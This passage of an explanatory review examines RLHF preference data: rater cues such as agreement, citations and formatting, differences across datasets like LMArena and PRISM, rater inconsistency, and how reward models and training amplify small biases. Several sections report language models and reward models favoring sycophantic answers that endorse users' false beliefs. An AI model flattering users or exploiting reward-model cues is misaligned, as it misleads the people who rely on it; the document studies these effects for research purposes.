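These crowd workers were not the users in the prompts, so the false answers did not flatter them. Some may have shared the misconception. Others presumably knew too little to tell that a persuasive argument was wrong, like the rater in the example who was only 60% sure. The experiment is therefore better evidence that raters mistake persuasiveness for truth than that they like being agreed with.

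Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own messages. Li and colleagues found that in 388 conversations where the user expressed an opinion, people most favored answers that supported it. In 401 conversations where the user's message contained a mistake or bias, GPT-4-Turbo most favored answers that corrected it, but correction was not among the three properties people favored most.

### When agreement is warranted

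An answer that agrees with a true claim is correct, so a preference for agreement could just be a preference for correct answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates these two preferences by having a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, identify the claims in users' messages and judge whether each was valid, contested, invalid or of some other status. The model also rated every answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test examples, the model's judgements of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

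The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

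In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters leaned towards agreement, but much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did so in 8.8%. The difference was similarly small in HH-RLHF and almost zero in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that Cheng and colleagues had found a small preference of this kind in four datasets.

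The exception is the +23.4 points for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. Voters there may well prefer to hear that they were in the right, and chance doesn't easily explain a gap that large in more than 100 comparisons. But the analysis doesn't control for length or tone, and whether a moral claim is invalid depends partly on the judge. Raters in Community Alignment showed almost no preference on the same kind of claim, so this is not a general habit of raters.

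These results weaken the idea that raters usually reward flattery. Human labels contain some preference for unwarranted agreement, but it is small on average and large only in particular groups of conversations. A reward model could still learn a general preference for agreement from the many cases where agreement was right.

### Citations

Citations are a more complicated cue, because raters can also use them to check the answer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examines human and AI preferences for cited answers to scientific questions. Its larger dataset contains 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers voted on answers by 23 models. The smaller one contains 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, in which 31 annotators who had or were working towards a PhD compared GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Raters in both projects could open the cited sources.

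The researchers counted the citations in each answer and measured how evenly they were spread over different sources:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer with eight citations has a diversity of 3 if they go to eight different papers, 1 if they are split evenly between two papers, and 0 if they all go to one.

For ResearchQA, the researchers also counted mismatches between the citation numbers in the text and the reference list. They fitted mixed-effects regressions that controlled for length and for how much of an answer's content was missing from the other answer. The table shows the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead over the other answer grows by one standard deviation. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

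| | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse sources | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| More citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| More mismatched references | not measured | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |

The negative effect of citation count comes from comparing answers whose citations are equally varied but differ in number, because the regression holds diversity fixed. The extra citations often repeat sources that the answer has already cited, which adds clutter without adding support, so the effect doesn't show that raters disliked evidence. Citing additional papers raises both count and diversity. An answer one standard deviation ahead on both would lose about 2 points in SciArena and gain about 5 in ResearchQA, so the overall effect of adding sources is unclear.

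The result counts against the simplest form of cue substitution, in which raters favor an answer with many citations regardless of what the citations contain. The penalty for mismatched references also seems sensible, since a citation number with no matching reference may indicate an invented source. But a rater can notice a mismatch without opening any of the papers. A varied list may mean that an answer draws on broad evidence, or it may only make the answer look that way. The study doesn't establish how often the raters read the sources or whether the sources supported the claims.

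The researchers stress that these are correlations. This matters most for ResearchQA, where every comparison involves the same two models and the regression doesn't include which model wrote which answer. If one model wrote better answers and also cited a wider range of papers, the regression would attribute part of the effect of better answers to citation diversity. The SciArena regression accounts for differences between models, which may be one reason its effects are smaller.

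An experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing cause, but its judges were four language models that couldn't open the sources. The researchers altered only the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. When they put in wrong years or scrambled the titles, the judges' preference for the altered answer fell by 6 to 20 points. When they swapped the web addresses between references, so that the links led to the wrong papers, it fell by only 2 to 4 points. Swapping the addresses makes it harder for a reader to check a claim than the other changes do, but it leaves the list looking almost normal. Repeating the experiment with human raters would show whether they respond to working references or to the appearance of a good list.

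### When relying on a cue is reasonable

A cue is useful to raters if it accompanies correctness in the answers they see. Confidence would be useful, for example, if a language model hedged only when it was likely to be wrong. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* broke this connection by using hidden instructions to set the model's tone regardless of whether its answers were correct, so confidence was bound to be a poor guide. The experiment shows that raters didn't adjust to this, but it doesn't measure how often confidence misleads them in ordinary data.

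Agreement with the user is a good cue when users are mostly right. If 80% of users' factual claims are true, a rater who always prefers the answer that agrees will be correct 80% of the time. But this rater will always reward the wrong answer in the other 20% of cases, when the user most needs a correction, and the average accuracy doesn't show that the errors are concentrated there.

How easily a model can fake a cue also matters. It can adopt a confident tone or repeat the user's opinion without knowing anything about the subject. Citing a variety of real papers that support the text is harder, though inventing plausible citations is easy. If raters verify even a few citations, a model that invents them risks being caught, but raters can only tell whether a confident tone is justified by checking the facts.

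Training can therefore make a cue less reliable, as it can with length. If a language model learns to sound equally confident in correct and incorrect answers, raters who relied on confidence to pick the correct answer 70% of the time will now be right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

### Whether experts are less affected

The log-odds calculation suggests that experts should be less affected by the cue even if they trust it as much as anyone else, because their knowledge is strong enough to outweigh it. The performance of the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since they did worse on the more plausible misconceptions, where they probably knew less. But the experiment included no experts for comparison.

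In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, the "experts" were the researchers. They found many errors that the crowd workers missed, possibly because they took more time rather than because they knew more about the topics. The experiment also used their judgements as the ground truth, so it could not show whether a confident tone misled them too.

The raters in the citation study were researchers or had doctoral training, yet their votes still varied with the number and spread of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* argues that even experts sometimes take shortcuts when they assess citations, but it had no lay raters, so it can't show whether experts take fewer shortcuts than lay raters do. The best direct comparison so far concerns length. Experts in MultiPref preferred verbose answers less strongly than non-experts did, and the same could well be true of confidence or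 citations.

Expertise is also narrow. A chemist is a layperson when rating an answer about contract law, and may be more willing than most to trust an answer that sounds scholarly. To separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of time, researchers could give specialists and non-specialists the same correct and incorrect answers, each in a confident and a hesitant version, with three minutes for some raters and half an hour for others. If non-specialists were fooled by the confident errors only when hurried, developers could improve their labels by paying for more time. If they were still fooled after half an hour, developers would need raters who know the subject.

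## How raters, settings and answer pairs change the criteria

Expertise is only one reason two people may judge the same answers differently. Raters' criteria also depend on where they judge, which answers they choose between, and whether they read the answers or hear them. Some raters contradict their own earlier judgements. Criteria drawn from one dataset can therefore mislead a developer who applies them to another.

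### Opposite preferences in different datasets

WIMHF normally learns separate features for each dataset, which makes datasets hard to compare. So Movva and colleagues picked 12 attributes general enough to occur in several of them. They had a language model judge which answer showed more of each attribute in 10,000 random pairs per dataset, then estimated how each attribute affected an answer's win rate, controlling for length. Several attributes raised the win rate in some datasets and lowered it in others.

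| Attribute | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke instead of advice | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| An informal tone, with jokes, exclamations or emoji | LMArena | PRISM |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Reddit users somewhat prefer informal answers. Among the features WIMHF learned from Reddit data alone, slang or informal language has an effect of +7 points, and a joke in place of detailed guidance +3 points.

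The conflict over refusals is much larger. On LMArena, refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points, the strongest effect of any feature. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this feature was most active and found that the refused requests were typically toxic and the winning answer had complied. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers an answer's win rate by 14 points. Avoiding sexual descriptions also lowers an answer's win rate on LMArena by 14 points, and this effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

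These results might suggest that LMArena's voters care less about harm than Anthropic's raters did. That may be partly true, but the comparison can't establish it. Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three probabilities:

P(prompt) × P(answers | prompt) × P(label | prompt, answers)

Raters' criteria depend partly on what they think they are doing. LMArena's voters judge answers to their own requests, and someone who asks for a violent story presumably wants to read it. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF partly to measure harmlessness, so refusing a dangerous request was close to a stated criterion. Reddit's labels come from upvotes on comments, and people can upvote a comment for being funny without endorsing it as advice. The same person could upvote a joke on Reddit and reject it as a paid rater. To separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the setting,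 researchers would need the different groups to judge the same pairs under the same instructions.

The directions of these effects are easier to compare than their sizes. PRISM's participants ranked up to four answers, and Movva and colleagues estimated preferences from only the top and bottom ones. From the Reddit data, they kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Both rules remove close calls, which probably makes preferences look stronger than they would in an ordinary set of pairs.

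### What the answers let raters express

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the choice of answers matters. Both projects gave people the same instruction, to start "values-guided" conversations with a chatbot, but they generated the answers differently. PRISM drew them independently from 21 language models, at a setting that makes output more random. Community Alignment prompted a single model to write four answers that expressed diverse values.

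As a result, the two sets of labels contain information about different attributes. PRISM's answers differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Asked about abortion or religion, one model might give substantial information while another declines to answer. The strongest feature in PRISM is giving an informative answer of several sentences instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. The two answers differ on this feature in 23% of pairs, and its effect is +44 points. PRISM's labels can also be used to measure how much opinion people want from a chatbot. Participants disliked answers that asserted definitive opinions (−8 points), but they disliked it even more when an answer refused to express any opinion on a controversial topic (−14).

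Community Alignment's answers differ more in what they recommend. Cautious, traditional choices have an effect of +17 points, out-of-the-way destinations −7 and luxury −10. None of the 31 features that Movva and colleagues could describe reliably in this dataset concerns refusals, so a developer who wanted to know how people react to refusals could learn a lot from PRISM but almost nothing from Community Alignment, although raters had the same task in both. Community Alignment's answers were generated by prompting for diverse values, but they also differed in style. In 16% of pairs, the answers differed in their use of prose or lists, and that difference had the largest effect in the dataset.

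The two answers also have to differ on an attribute in enough pairs to estimate its effect precisely. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 pairs. If one answer refuses and the other complies in 20% of them, the developer has 1,000 relevant votes and can estimate the share won by refusals to within about 3 percentage points. If this happens in only 1% of pairs, there are 50 relevant votes and the margin is about 14 points. A weak or missing effect may then mean only that raters rarely had to choose between a refusal and a compliant answer.

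The number of significant features is a poor measure of how principled raters are. In Community Alignment, 29 of the 31 features significantly predict the labels, compared with 13 of 23 in PRISM. But Community Alignment is the largest dataset in the analysis, so smaller effects reach significance.

### Differences between people in the same project

Raters also differ when the instructions and the source of the answers are the same. Community Alignment's raters differ most on whether they prefer prose or lists, with 18% preferring prose. The next most divisive attributes have about half the spread.

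If we again assume that preferences follow a normal distribution, the published averages and spreads imply that about 13% of raters would prefer a draft in free prose to one that follows an outline or letter template, and about 10% would favour an emphasis on sustainability. Only about 4% would prefer an answer that turns a practical question into an ethical or philosophical one. On most attributes, then, these raters differ more in how strongly they feel than in which side they take.

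Some of the differences between raters are demographic. The preference for lists varies with age, education and gender. The reaction to sustainability varies with country and political views, and the preference for cautious, traditional choices varies with country. The tests show that the groups differ, but not that the differences are large. Each test also considers only one characteristic, so a difference between countries could really be a difference in age. Movva and colleagues kept only English prompts, so the comparison between countries could understate cultural differences.

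### Reading and listening

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested whether people judge an answer differently when they hear it instead of reading it. They took 100 pairs of answers from PRISM's everyday conversations and converted them to synthetic speech. They randomly assigned 53 people to read the answers and 53 to listen to them, and 94 remained after an attention check. Each participant judged 20 pairs, with the two answers presented one after the other. Participants scored both answers on an unnumbered slider from 1 to 100, then chose a winner or declared a tie.

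The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation. For a single rater, this is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, not from differences between raters or from chance. It was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. Averaging over more raters makes the scores more reliable:

R_k = k·R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·R₁)

R₁ is the reliability of one rater, and R_k is the reliability of the average of k raters. The table shows the results of applying this formula to the study's figures.

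| Raters per answer | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

By a common guideline, reliability below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and 0.75 to 0.9 is good. Reliability was poor with one rater and moderate with three or four. With about nine, it was good for audio and just short of good for text. The difference between text and audio could easily be due to chance.

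These numbers apply to average scores for single answers, but a developer usually needs to know which of two answers is better, so they are not a universal rule for collecting labels. The number of votes a pair needs may range from one, when one answer is clearly better, to more than nine when the two are close. HelpSteer3's three to five judgements per pair would be only moderately reliable if its raters were as inconsistent as these participants, but its detailed guidelines probably make its raters more consistent.

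Each group was fairly reliable, but readers and listeners gave the same answer the higher average score in only 53 of the 100 pairs, about what chance would produce. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because two groups of readers would also split on close pairs, and agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues excluded those pairs. A mixed-effects model gives better evidence that the medium mattered. The effect of listening varied from prompt to prompt by more than chance would explain, although listening did not shift preferences in one direction overall. The winner changed between reading and listening in 68% of the pairs that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of the others.

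Length probably explains some of the changes. Longer answers received higher scores in both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers. This difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), so it needs replication. Readers can see at a glance that an answer is long and skim it, while listeners have to hear all of it. In their written reasons, readers more often used words such as "detail", and listeners more often mentioned the "user" and "help".

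People tended to give a higher score to whichever answer came second, regardless of the medium. This effect may be smaller in preference projects, because readers usually see both answers side by side.

The experiment used American participants, harmless topics and synthetic speech based on text that models had written for reading. The results therefore apply to the common practice of turning text into speech, and people may judge natural conversation differently. A more expressive voice brought listeners' judgements closer to readers' in one respect, the size of the gap between the two answers' scores when they picked a winner.

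### Taste, unclear requests and mistakes

Collecting more votes helps when raters disagree by chance, but chance is only one cause of disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or errors, and signal when it comes from raters' beliefs and experience. It recommends removing the noise and keeping a record of the signal. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes by whether they arise in the material, the task or the rater. It also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind.

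*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 rater disagreements over language-model answers from each of two preference datasets and grouped the causes into unclear requests, response style, refusals and errors.

An unclear request can have two good answers. If a user asks how to clean a mouse, one answer might explain how to wipe a computer mouse and the other how to bathe a pet. Two raters can vote for different answers because they understood the question differently, even if they agree completely about what makes advice good. Raters who understand the question the same way can still disagree over style, such as whether to use headings or paragraphs, and those disagreements are closer to pure taste.

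Errors cause disagreement because some raters miss them or think they matter less. *Diverging Preferences* cites earlier evidence that whether people judge an answer to be correct almost always matches how they judge its overall quality. If so, many splits over an incorrect answer probably happen because some raters missed the mistake, not because they value truth less.

Disagreements about refusals can have more than one of these causes. Two raters may have different values about safety, or only one may think the request was harmless. *Diverging Preferences* also found that raters disagree when both answers refuse and they have to decide which does so better.

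The distinction matters because a 60–40 split looks the same whatever caused it. The table shows how the causes could be told apart.

| Cause of the split | What would change the votes | What more votes would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Very little | How many people share each taste |
| Unclear request | Telling raters what the user meant | How many people assume each meaning |
| Missed error | Pointing out the error | How many people notice it |

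In the last case, the majority can be wrong. A developer who treats every minority vote as a legitimate taste would keep mistakes in the data, but discarding all minority votes would also remove those of people who prefer prose.

### Raters who contradict themselves

A difference in values between people cannot explain why one person scores the same answer differently on two occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research to interpret such cases. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave answers that were only weakly related. He concluded that many had no stable opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' responses into four kinds:

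- A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no real preference but has to enter something. The person who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 is their main example.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
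- A measurement artefact comes from confusion or from a fault in the task. In one case, a chatbot merely repeated the user's message and received 47 once and 1 another time. The rater probably hadn't read it properly when giving the 47.
- A genuine preference reflects something the rater values and should normally survive repetition and rewording. It can still be unsettled. One rater scored a chatbot's agreement with a political statement at 63 and 85.

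Of the 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues classified in PRISM, 25 were non-attitudes, 14 were constructed preferences, four were measurement artefacts and one was a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks or similar exchanges were non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks were. The researchers take this pattern as support for their categories, but it is partly a product of their method, because they used the type of content to decide whether a stable preference was plausible.

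The researchers chose these 44 from 136 inconsistently scored pairs of similar exchanges. In 71 of the 136, the prompts or answers differed, so a different score could be reasonable. Someone who scores an exchange three times can contribute more than one pair.

The test of wording used a different dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. People's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for questions about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24% for questions about overriding a reactor's safety systems.

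In the last two pairs, averaging over more raters would largely cancel the effect of wording for the app but not for the reactor. Individuals changed their minds about the app in both directions, and its two versions had average scores of 48 and 49. For the reactor, the wording pushed people the same way, and the averages were 80 and 65.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how much the choice of raters affects a group's verdict. They calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater on each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

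inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance in random sets of the same rater's scores

Raters whose ratios were below the median gave harm scores 13 points higher than the other raters did. When the researchers removed the raters with high ratios, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

This shows that verdicts on many prompts depend on who is on the panel, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. The ratio counts all variation within a theme as inconsistency, although some prompts about self-harm are more dangerous than others. A rater who gives every such prompt 100 gets a very low ratio, while one who separates mild prompts from severe ones gets a higher one. That could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. In simulations with panels of five, using only the more consistent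 half of the raters flipped 17 verdicts, but using only the less consistent half also flipped 11. Some borderline verdicts would probably flip with any change of panel.

Age, education, political views and the other recorded traits barely predicted how inconsistent a rater was. Differences between themes explained more than four times as much of the variance in inconsistency as differences between raters did. Developers therefore can't fix the inconsistency by screening out one type of person, and the same rater will probably be more consistent on some themes than on others.

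None of these results comes from pairwise labels, and the scores in PluriHarms were for prompts alone. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Raters who agree for the wrong reason

The two reactor prompts show that wording can push many people the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that working conditions could do this too. They worry that people who label distressing material under pressure and with little support might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, whether or not those answers are more useful. If one contractor employs hundreds of people under similar conditions, their preferences could shift together.

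A simple equation describes the effect on the labels:

average preference = p₀ + f·δ

Here p₀ is the probability that raters choose the comforting answer under normal conditions, f is the share of labels made under strain, and δ is how much strain changes that probability. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises that probability by 15 percentage points, the overall probability rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the 53% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it back to 50%.

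Shared conditions can also make a large group of raters less informative than it seems. If each rater gives one label, the effective number of labels is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between their judgements. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters directly.

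If strain pushes raters toward comforting answers, checks on agreement would not expose the shift, and a project that uses agreement to measure label quality could even record an improvement. Suppose two answers are equally good and raters choose between them at random. Two raters will agree half the time. If strain gives each rater an 80% chance of choosing the comforting answer, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

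The same reasoning applies to hidden criteria unrelated to strain. In the comparison of text and audio, people gave longer answers higher scores. A shared preference for length widens the gap between the average scores of long and short answers, which raises the intraclass correlation. Nine raters can therefore give a reliable score that partly measures length.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk base their hypothesis on evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and workers who label unsafe material, and state that they have no direct evidence of a similar change in preference raters. Their planned pilot study would look for signs of the effect in the answers of publicly available models rather than test people. Even a positive result would be ambiguous, because a company may train its model to be comforting on purpose. A more direct prediction is that raters' preference for validating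 answers grows with their exposure to distressing content, but testing it would require records that only the companies and their contractors hold.

The audio study offers a little evidence about ordinary fatigue. Participants worked faster as they went on, but their average scores did not drift over 20 pairs, which took about 26 minutes for readers and 45 minutes for listeners at the average pace. The researchers had removed anything distressing, and weeks of difficult work could have a different effect. The attributes people reward could also change without changing the average score.

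Researchers could test the idea without company records by randomly assigning raters to see either moderately upsetting or neutral material, with suitable safeguards. All the raters would then judge the same pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair would give the same advice, but one would open with emotional support. If the two groups chose differently, the material would have changed their criteria, even if raters within each group agreed with one another.

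## What the reward model learns from hidden criteria

When many raters favour the same feature, the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that have it. Training a language model on those scores can then turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong tendency in the model's answers.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared tilt

As the example of strained raters showed, collecting more labels averages out random variation but not a preference that raters share. Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally useful answers that differ only in style, and choose the version with bold type 52% of the time. With 100 votes, the standard error is 5 percentage points, too large to distinguish 52% from an even split. With 10,000 votes, it is 0.5 points, so 52% is four standard errors from an even split. A reward model can therefore learn the preference for bold type more easily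 from the larger dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that a lasting shift in one direction remains after averaging even when raters' states are independent of one another.

Random mistakes also pull every measured preference toward 50%. If raters clicked the wrong button in 10% of votes, a 52% preference would appear as 51.6%, and a 90% preference for correct answers would appear as 82%. Collecting more votes would make these smaller figures more precise but would not correct them.

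### How a 52–48 preference becomes 69–31

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52% win rate corresponds to a score difference of ln(52/48), or 0.08. That looks negligible, but what matters is its size relative to a setting called β. The standard training objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the language model has drifted from the model it started as. A small β lets it drift further in search of reward. The best solution to this objective is

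new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the answer's reward. For two styles whose rewards differ by 0.08, this means that training multiplies the odds of the favoured style by exp(0.08/β), which is the same as raising 52/48 to the power 1/β. The table shows how often a model that started with an even split would use the favoured style.

| Score difference the reward model learned | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
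|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (half the raters' tilt) | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.08 (exactly the raters' tilt) | 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 0.16 (twice the raters' tilt) | 54% | 83% | 96% |

At β = 1, the language model would use bold type exactly as often as raters chose it. At smaller values, it exaggerates their preference, even though the reward model has learned that preference perfectly. The effect is larger when the preference is stronger. If the more formatted answer wins 60% of votes, as on LMArena at equal length, the same calculation shows that the language model would produce the more formatted answer 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

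A reward model may give a cue too much weight if the cue is a proxy for something the model can't detect, as length was for correctness in the earlier worked example. It may give a cue too little weight if the paired answers rarely differ in it. Its scores can also be too large or too small overall. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. The multiplication doesn't change the order of the answers, so a test that checks only which answer ranks higher can't detect it.

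The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The language model reaches the best solution, whereas real training usually stops short of it.
- The tilt is the same for every prompt.
- Everything else that affects the reward varies in the same way in both styles. If bold answers also tended to be better or worse, that difference would be added to the 0.08.
- The model starts with an even split. If it had used bold type in only 5% of its answers, the share would rise to about 10% at β = 0.1 and 21% at β = 0.05.

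The percentages therefore illustrate how amplification works and don't predict the behaviour of any particular model.

### A few hundred biased pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled experiment on how little biased data it takes to change a reward model. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4, not people, had scored the answers. They removed all pairs containing the format they wanted to study, either bold type or lists. They then added pairs in which the same answer appeared with and without the format, always labelling the formatted version as the winner. After training reward models on these mixtures, they counted how often each model scored the formatted version higher in 200 test pairs.

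| Share of biased pairs added | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% was no more than about 500. But the preference for formatting in those pairs was unusually clear, because the two answers differed only in format, the formatted one always won, and the researchers had removed the pairs that might have contradicted this. In ordinary data, a plain answer often beats a formatted one for other reasons, so the same number of pairs would probably have less effect.

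The 88% also isn't comparable with the share of raters who choose bold type. A reward model that had learned exactly a 52–48 preference would score the bold version 0.08 higher in every otherwise identical pair, so the bold version would score higher 100% of the time. A count of which version scores higher shows the direction and consistency of a preference, but not its size. Researchers would have to compare the size of the score difference with the raters' votes to find out whether the reward model has exaggerated the preference.

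Zhang and colleagues next used the reward models to train language models. In one experiment, a version of Llama 3 wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and the language model learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation. It used more bold type and lists after training with each of the four reward models they tried, including the one trained without the added pairs.

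Repeating this process strengthened the bias. The researchers split the prompts into three batches and had the language model write new answers before each round. After one round on 20,000 pairs, the model was about as biased as one trained once on 60,000, and later rounds made it more biased. The researchers also measured each round's drift from the previous round's model instead of the original, which allows small changes to compound. In the 52–48 example with β = 0.1, three complete rounds would raise the favoured style's share from 50% to 69%, then 83%, then 92%.

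### Where people and reward models disagree

In the format experiment, researchers planted a preference that no rater had expressed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people directly on five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers used GPT-4o to build 100 matched pairs. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to show more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions in a pair were rewrites, they were more likely to share any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the scores of four open reward models.

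On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's. The difference in sign matters more than the ratio, because it means people slightly tended to choose answers without the features that the reward model favoured.

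The reward models disagreed with the majority vote in 39.4% of pairs overall. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, so random choices would have matched the majority more often on those features. Disagreement was lowest for list structure, at around 15%, mostly because the reward models and people both usually favoured the list version. The reward models did so in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about as often. At those rates, they would disagree in only 19% of pairs even if their choices were otherwise unrelated.

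On sycophancy, the reward models favoured the more agreeable version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with people in 40.6% of individual pairs. Similar overall rates therefore don't show that a reward model has learned when people want agreement. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the human labels, since three votes measure people's preferences imprecisely.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The preference for lists was even stronger among the people who judged the matched pairs, so the reward models had probably learned a preference that people actually have. But those people liked jargon less than the training labels suggested.

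The difference has several possible explanations. Answers with technical terms may have been better informed, in which case raters chose them for their content and the reward model learned to reward the terms. Jargon may also be more noticeable when it is the only difference between two answers. Finally, the two sets of labels came from different people, and the training collection included data designed to correct biases in automatic judges, so it doesn't reflect only ordinary raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* can't distinguish these explanations, but the first is what we would expect from the worked example.

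The researchers repeated the comparison with three commercial language models as judges. The models favoured the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with such models could therefore make sycophancy worse.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training on human preferences makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. They divide a model's possible answers to such a user into those that agree and those that don't. If p is the share that agree before training, the change in that share is

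change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over the others, and Z is the average over all answers. The formula also gives the rise from 50% to 69% in the bold type example, where p is one half and m₁ is exp(0.8) times m₀ at β = 0.1.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always corrects the user, so training can add little sycophancy. It is largest when the model corrects the user about half the time. This suggests that a model that already states the facts reliably is less likely to become sycophantic in training, unless the gap in rewards is very large.

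When training is gentle, whether agreement with the user becomes more or less common depends only on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose the answers that correct the user all score 0.2, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 10% score 1. Correcting answers have the higher average, 0.2 against 0.1, so a developer who checked only average rewards would expect training to reduce agreement. From an even split, training at β = 1 would reduce it slightly, to 49%. Stronger training, at β = 0.1, would raise it to 99.7%, because the language model would learn to produce the few agreeing answers that score 1.

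Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create it. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and they average these over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly, the average reward gap favours agreement if and only if the average log-odds is positive.

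Counting votes can give a different result. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. Agreement then gets 54% of all votes, but the average reward favours correction because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences, giving average log-odds of −0.09. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes badly, the rule holds only when the average log-odds are far from zero compared with the error.

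The researchers tested part of this account on factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but the answers that endorsed the error had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of them.

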